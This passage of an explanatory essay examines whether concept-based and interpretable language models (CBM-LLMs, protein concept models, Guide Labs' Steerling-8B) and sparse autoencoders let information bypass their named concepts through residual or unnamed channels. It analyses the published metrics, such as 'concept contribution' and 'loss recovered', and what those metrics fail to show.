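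In his 2026 defence, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely affect corrections on shifted inputs. He sets the safety objections aside mainly because spurious cues are a problem for neural networks in general. That reply does not cover leakage poisoning. An ordinary CBM can also misread a noisy photograph, but a person who corrects all its concepts removes the photograph's influence on the answer. With a side channel, the photograph can still affect the answer after the person has corrected every concept.

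## Does the same bypass appear in language models?

A bird classifier chooses once among 200 species, while a language model repeatedly chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands. No practical list of named concepts holds enough information to determine every token, so designers who build a language model around named concepts add a path for the information the concepts miss. An ordinary language model has no such path, but when researchers decompose its internal activity after training, the nearest equivalent is the part that the decomposition fails to reproduce.

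The performance and routing figures for the three concept-based models below are their developers' own.

### When the concepts are topics

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) turns the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 into a text generator with named concepts. An unnamed layer sits beside the concept layer, and a linear head uses both to score every token. The concepts are each dataset's labels, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. Knowing which of these four topics an article covers provides at most 2 bits of information. A 100-token text contains 100 bits even at one bit per token, so the named topics can account for very little of it.

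The unnamed layer can also carry the topic, so turning up the "sport" concept may change nothing. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to discourage this. A linear classifier learns to recognise the topic from the unnamed layer, while that layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uniform. They test the result by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generating text without a prompt, and having a separate classifier check the topic.

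| Dataset | Concepts | Chance | Steering works: ordinary training | Steering works: adversarial training | Concept accuracy: ordinary | Concept accuracy: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| AGNews (news) | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

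As with the image classifiers, concept accuracy does not reveal the bypass. It is almost the same with and without adversarial training, although steering works far better with it. Sun and colleagues describe steering without adversarial training as close to random. That is fair for the film reviews, but on the last two datasets it works two to three times as often as chance, so the head was using the concepts to some extent. The adversarial classifier is linear, so the unnamed layer might still encode the topic nonlinearly.

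The main results do not include the share of each prediction that comes from the unnamed layer. They do include perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict. On Yelp, perplexity is 13.0 for the adversarial model and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. On DBpedia, the concept model does slightly better (37.6 against 41.5). These figures measure how fluent each model's output is, because they come from another copy of Llama 3 reading that output. They therefore cannot show how much legibility worsens a model's predictions of text that people wrote.

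A second version of the model classifies texts and has no unnamed layer, but the labels used to train its concepts depend on each text's correct class. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a correction step sets a concept's target to zero for every text from another class. If a negative review praises the lobster and complains about the price, its target for "amazing flavors" is zero. With this step, the model reaches 98.1% accuracy on Yelp, against 97.8% for a black-box model, so it seems to lose no accuracy by being legible. Without the step, its accuracy is 93.1%. Some of the five-point gain may come from removing wrong labels, but the step also trains the model to produce concept scores that reflect the class, much as the voted bird labels do.

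### Concepts that describe a whole protein

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, apply the idea to proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Their model fills in masked amino acids using 718 concepts, such as biological function and how strongly the protein repels water. The scores for the amino acids at position i are

scores at i = Az + Buᵢ

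Here z holds the named concepts, uᵢ is an unnamed vector for that position, and A and B are the head's weights. The model computes z once for the whole protein, so for two masked positions i and j,

scores at i − scores at j = B(uᵢ − uⱼ)

The named concepts can make an amino acid more likely throughout the protein, but only the unnamed path can make it more likely at one masked position than at another. This part of the bypass comes from the model's design, so better training could not remove it.

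To keep the two paths distinct, Ismail and colleagues penalise the cosine similarity between the named and unnamed vectors. They say this encourages separation but does not guarantee it. For example, the vectors (c, 0) and (0, c) are always at right angles, yet both contain c.

With 150 million parameters, the model has a perplexity of 3.20 on a set of antibodies, compared with 2.97 for an unrestricted model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, its perplexity is 2.50, better than the 3.01 of the protein model ESM2, but the two models were trained on different datasets. Interventions on its concepts changed the targeted property about three times as much as in the baseline models, so the named path affects the output. Neither the perplexities nor the interventions show how much of the prediction depends on the unnamed path.

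### Three parts that add up to the whole

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has a far longer list of concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always predicting the next one. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it splits the hidden state h, the list of numbers from which the head scores the next tokens, into three parts:

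h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 known concepts learned from labelled text. The second, u, comes from 101,196 "discovered" concepts learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as the remainder. Suppose h is (5, 3), the known concepts supply (3, 0) and the discovered ones supply (1, 2). The residual is then (1, 1). If the concepts supplied nothing, the residual would be (5, 3), and the head would still receive (5, 3). The split shows where a score comes from, but it does not limit what reaches the head. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no residual in this sum, so the head received only k + u.

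Only training discourages the model from relying on the residual. Dropout randomly switches the residual off, at a rate of 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in a shorter second stage. One penalty trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out, and another reduces the covariance between the known and discovered parts. The second penalty can miss nonlinear copies, as decorrelation can in image models.

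The known concepts can leak too. Their labels apply to passages of roughly 150 to 250 tokens, and training compares each label with the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's scores at each token. If a passage has the label "dessert" and the words "ice cream" get a score of 0.99, P is at least 0.99 whatever the other scores are. The other scores could then carry other information while barely changing P. The technical report notes the risk of leakage, and its remedy is to replace predicted concepts with labelled ones for part of training. The second stage phases this out because no labels are available when people use the model.

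### What the 84% measures

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model in February, states that over 84% of each token's score comes from the concept module. The technical report, published in June, gives 87.6% for the final model. It defines this share, called concept contribution, as

(|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the token's score, ignoring its sign.

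Concept contribution includes the discovered concepts as well as the *named* ones, and the discovered concepts outnumber the known ones three to one. It can also be high when the residual determines the answer. Suppose the known concepts add 4 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 2. Concept contribution is (4 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4 + 2) = 80%, but the known and discovered concepts cancel out, so the whole net score comes from the residual.

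Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs did this with the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. The technical report also compares models of about a billion parameters trained with and without a residual. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings for a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Guessing gives 25%, so training without the residual cut the margin over chance by nearly half.

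Both results can be true because dropout had trained the finished model to work without its residual, and a multiple-choice score changes only if a different option ranks first. But the discovered concepts stayed on in both experiments. Measuring the legibility cost would require switching them off too, then checking the known concepts' scores for leakage.

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These models differ in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using concepts. Guide Labs also trained pairs of models with and without the concept module and found that the module reduced performance only slightly. But the residual restores the full hidden state, so this result is little evidence of how well the named concepts would perform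 alone.

### Are the discovered concepts named?

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains how the discovered concepts are named after training. Each concept has a vector, and multiplying it by the head's weights shows which tokens the concept makes more likely. If these are tokens such as "colour" and "favour", the concept is named "British spelling". On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's vectors, most discovered concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model given the top tokens and labels rated both groups at about 7 to 8 out of 10 for crispness.

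These checks show which tokens a concept promotes, but not when the concept is active. Someone who reads the label "British spelling" can't tell whether the concept also responds to texts about cricket. Until someone tests the label on new text, a discovered concept is closer to an unnamed unit with a plausible label than to a concept with a known meaning.

An online forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises the broader objection that training the model's features to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the listed concepts have no causal effect on its output. Steering experiments in the technical report partly address this. When the researchers added a target concept's vector to the hidden states of a late checkpoint, the concept's judged presence in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a score of 0.91 and much better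 prose. The vectors can therefore influence the text, but the researchers added them in earlier layers, at strengths they chose, so the experiments do not show that a concept listed for an ordinary answer helped cause it.

### Models decomposed after training

The same forum post describes Steerling-8B as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the head. The comparison is useful, but in most research the autoencoder comes after the language model has finished training. Its reconstruction of an activation h, the list of numbers at some point inside the model, leaves an error e:

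h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + e

Each vᵢ is the vector of a feature and aᵢ is how active it is.

The size of e alone doesn't show whether it matters, because the language model may not use that part of the activation. Researchers therefore run the model on ordinary text, replace h with the reconstruction h − e, let the later layers continue, and measure how much worse the predictions become. A common summary compares this with deleting the activation altogether:

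loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss after deletion − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2 and the loss after deletion is 8.0. The reconstruction recovers (8.0 − 3.2) ÷ (8.0 − 3.0) = 96% of the loss, but perplexity, which is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, still rises 22%, from 20.1 to 24.5. The recovered percentage is high because deleting an activation raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

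In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The reconstruction error is partly predictable, so it is not just random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and that larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did.

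The autoencoder's reconstruction error still differs from a side channel. Training rewards a concept model for passing along task information that its concepts lack. An ordinary language model learned to use the whole activation before the autoencoder existed, so the error reflects the autoencoder's limits rather than a bypass the model learned. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction can also give later layers inputs unlike any in training, which may itself hurt the model's performance.

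A small reconstruction error also doesn't mean that people have the right words for what the model represents. Suppose an autoencoder has features for red wings and long beaks but none for tails, so the tail ends up in the error. A larger autoencoder may learn a tail feature and shrink the error, even though nobody has named that feature and the language model hasn't changed. The features also depend partly on the method. Guide Labs points out that the same activations can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, and its technical report adds that a feature may help reconstruct an activation without being a unit that the model uses. The company sells an alternative, but both points are sound. Espinosa Zarlenga sees steering with well-separated features as a form of benign leakage, because work on autoencoders tries to locate unnamed information rather than remove it.

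### Does the unnamed share grow with scale?

A fair test would make the model larger while keeping the concept list and the task the same. Results for larger autoencoders don't qualify, because the feature list grows while the language model stays fixed.

The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which describes two families of models that Guide Labs trained at many sizes with the same concept library and data source. One family predicts the next token and the other uses diffusion. In both, concept contribution rose with training compute, so the residual's share fell. The trend is noisy, and the fitted curves account for 63% and 52% of the variation between models.

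The diffusion curve, extended to Steerling-8B, predicts a concept contribution of 91.9%, and the actual figure is 87.6%. The technical report treats these as close, but the residual's share is 12.4%, about 50% more than the predicted 8.1%. The model's size may not be the reason, because Steerling-8B also had different data and a second training stage.

The unnamed share, which comes from discovered concepts and the residual, could grow while concept contribution rises. Suppose a small model gets 60% of its scores from known concepts, 20% from discovered ones and 20% from the residual, and a large model gets 40%, 50% and 10%. Concept contribution rises from 80% to 90%, but the unnamed share also rises, from 40% to 60%. The published scaling results combine known and discovered concepts, so they can't rule this out.

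The residual's share also depends on choices unrelated to missing concepts. In one test with models of about a billion parameters, storing the discovered concepts' vectors in a compressed form raised the share from about 10% to 20%, while the concept list, data and performance stayed the same.

Concept contribution also does not follow capability closely. During Steerling-8B's main training run, it rose from 62% to 85%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. In the second stage, MMLU accuracy rose from 29.8% to 46.4% and concept contribution from 85.1% to 87.6%, but the data, the dropout rate and several other settings changed at the same time. No published comparison appears to keep the vocabulary and the task fixed and report the share of named concepts separately, so it remains unknown whether more capable language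 models depend more on what people have not named.
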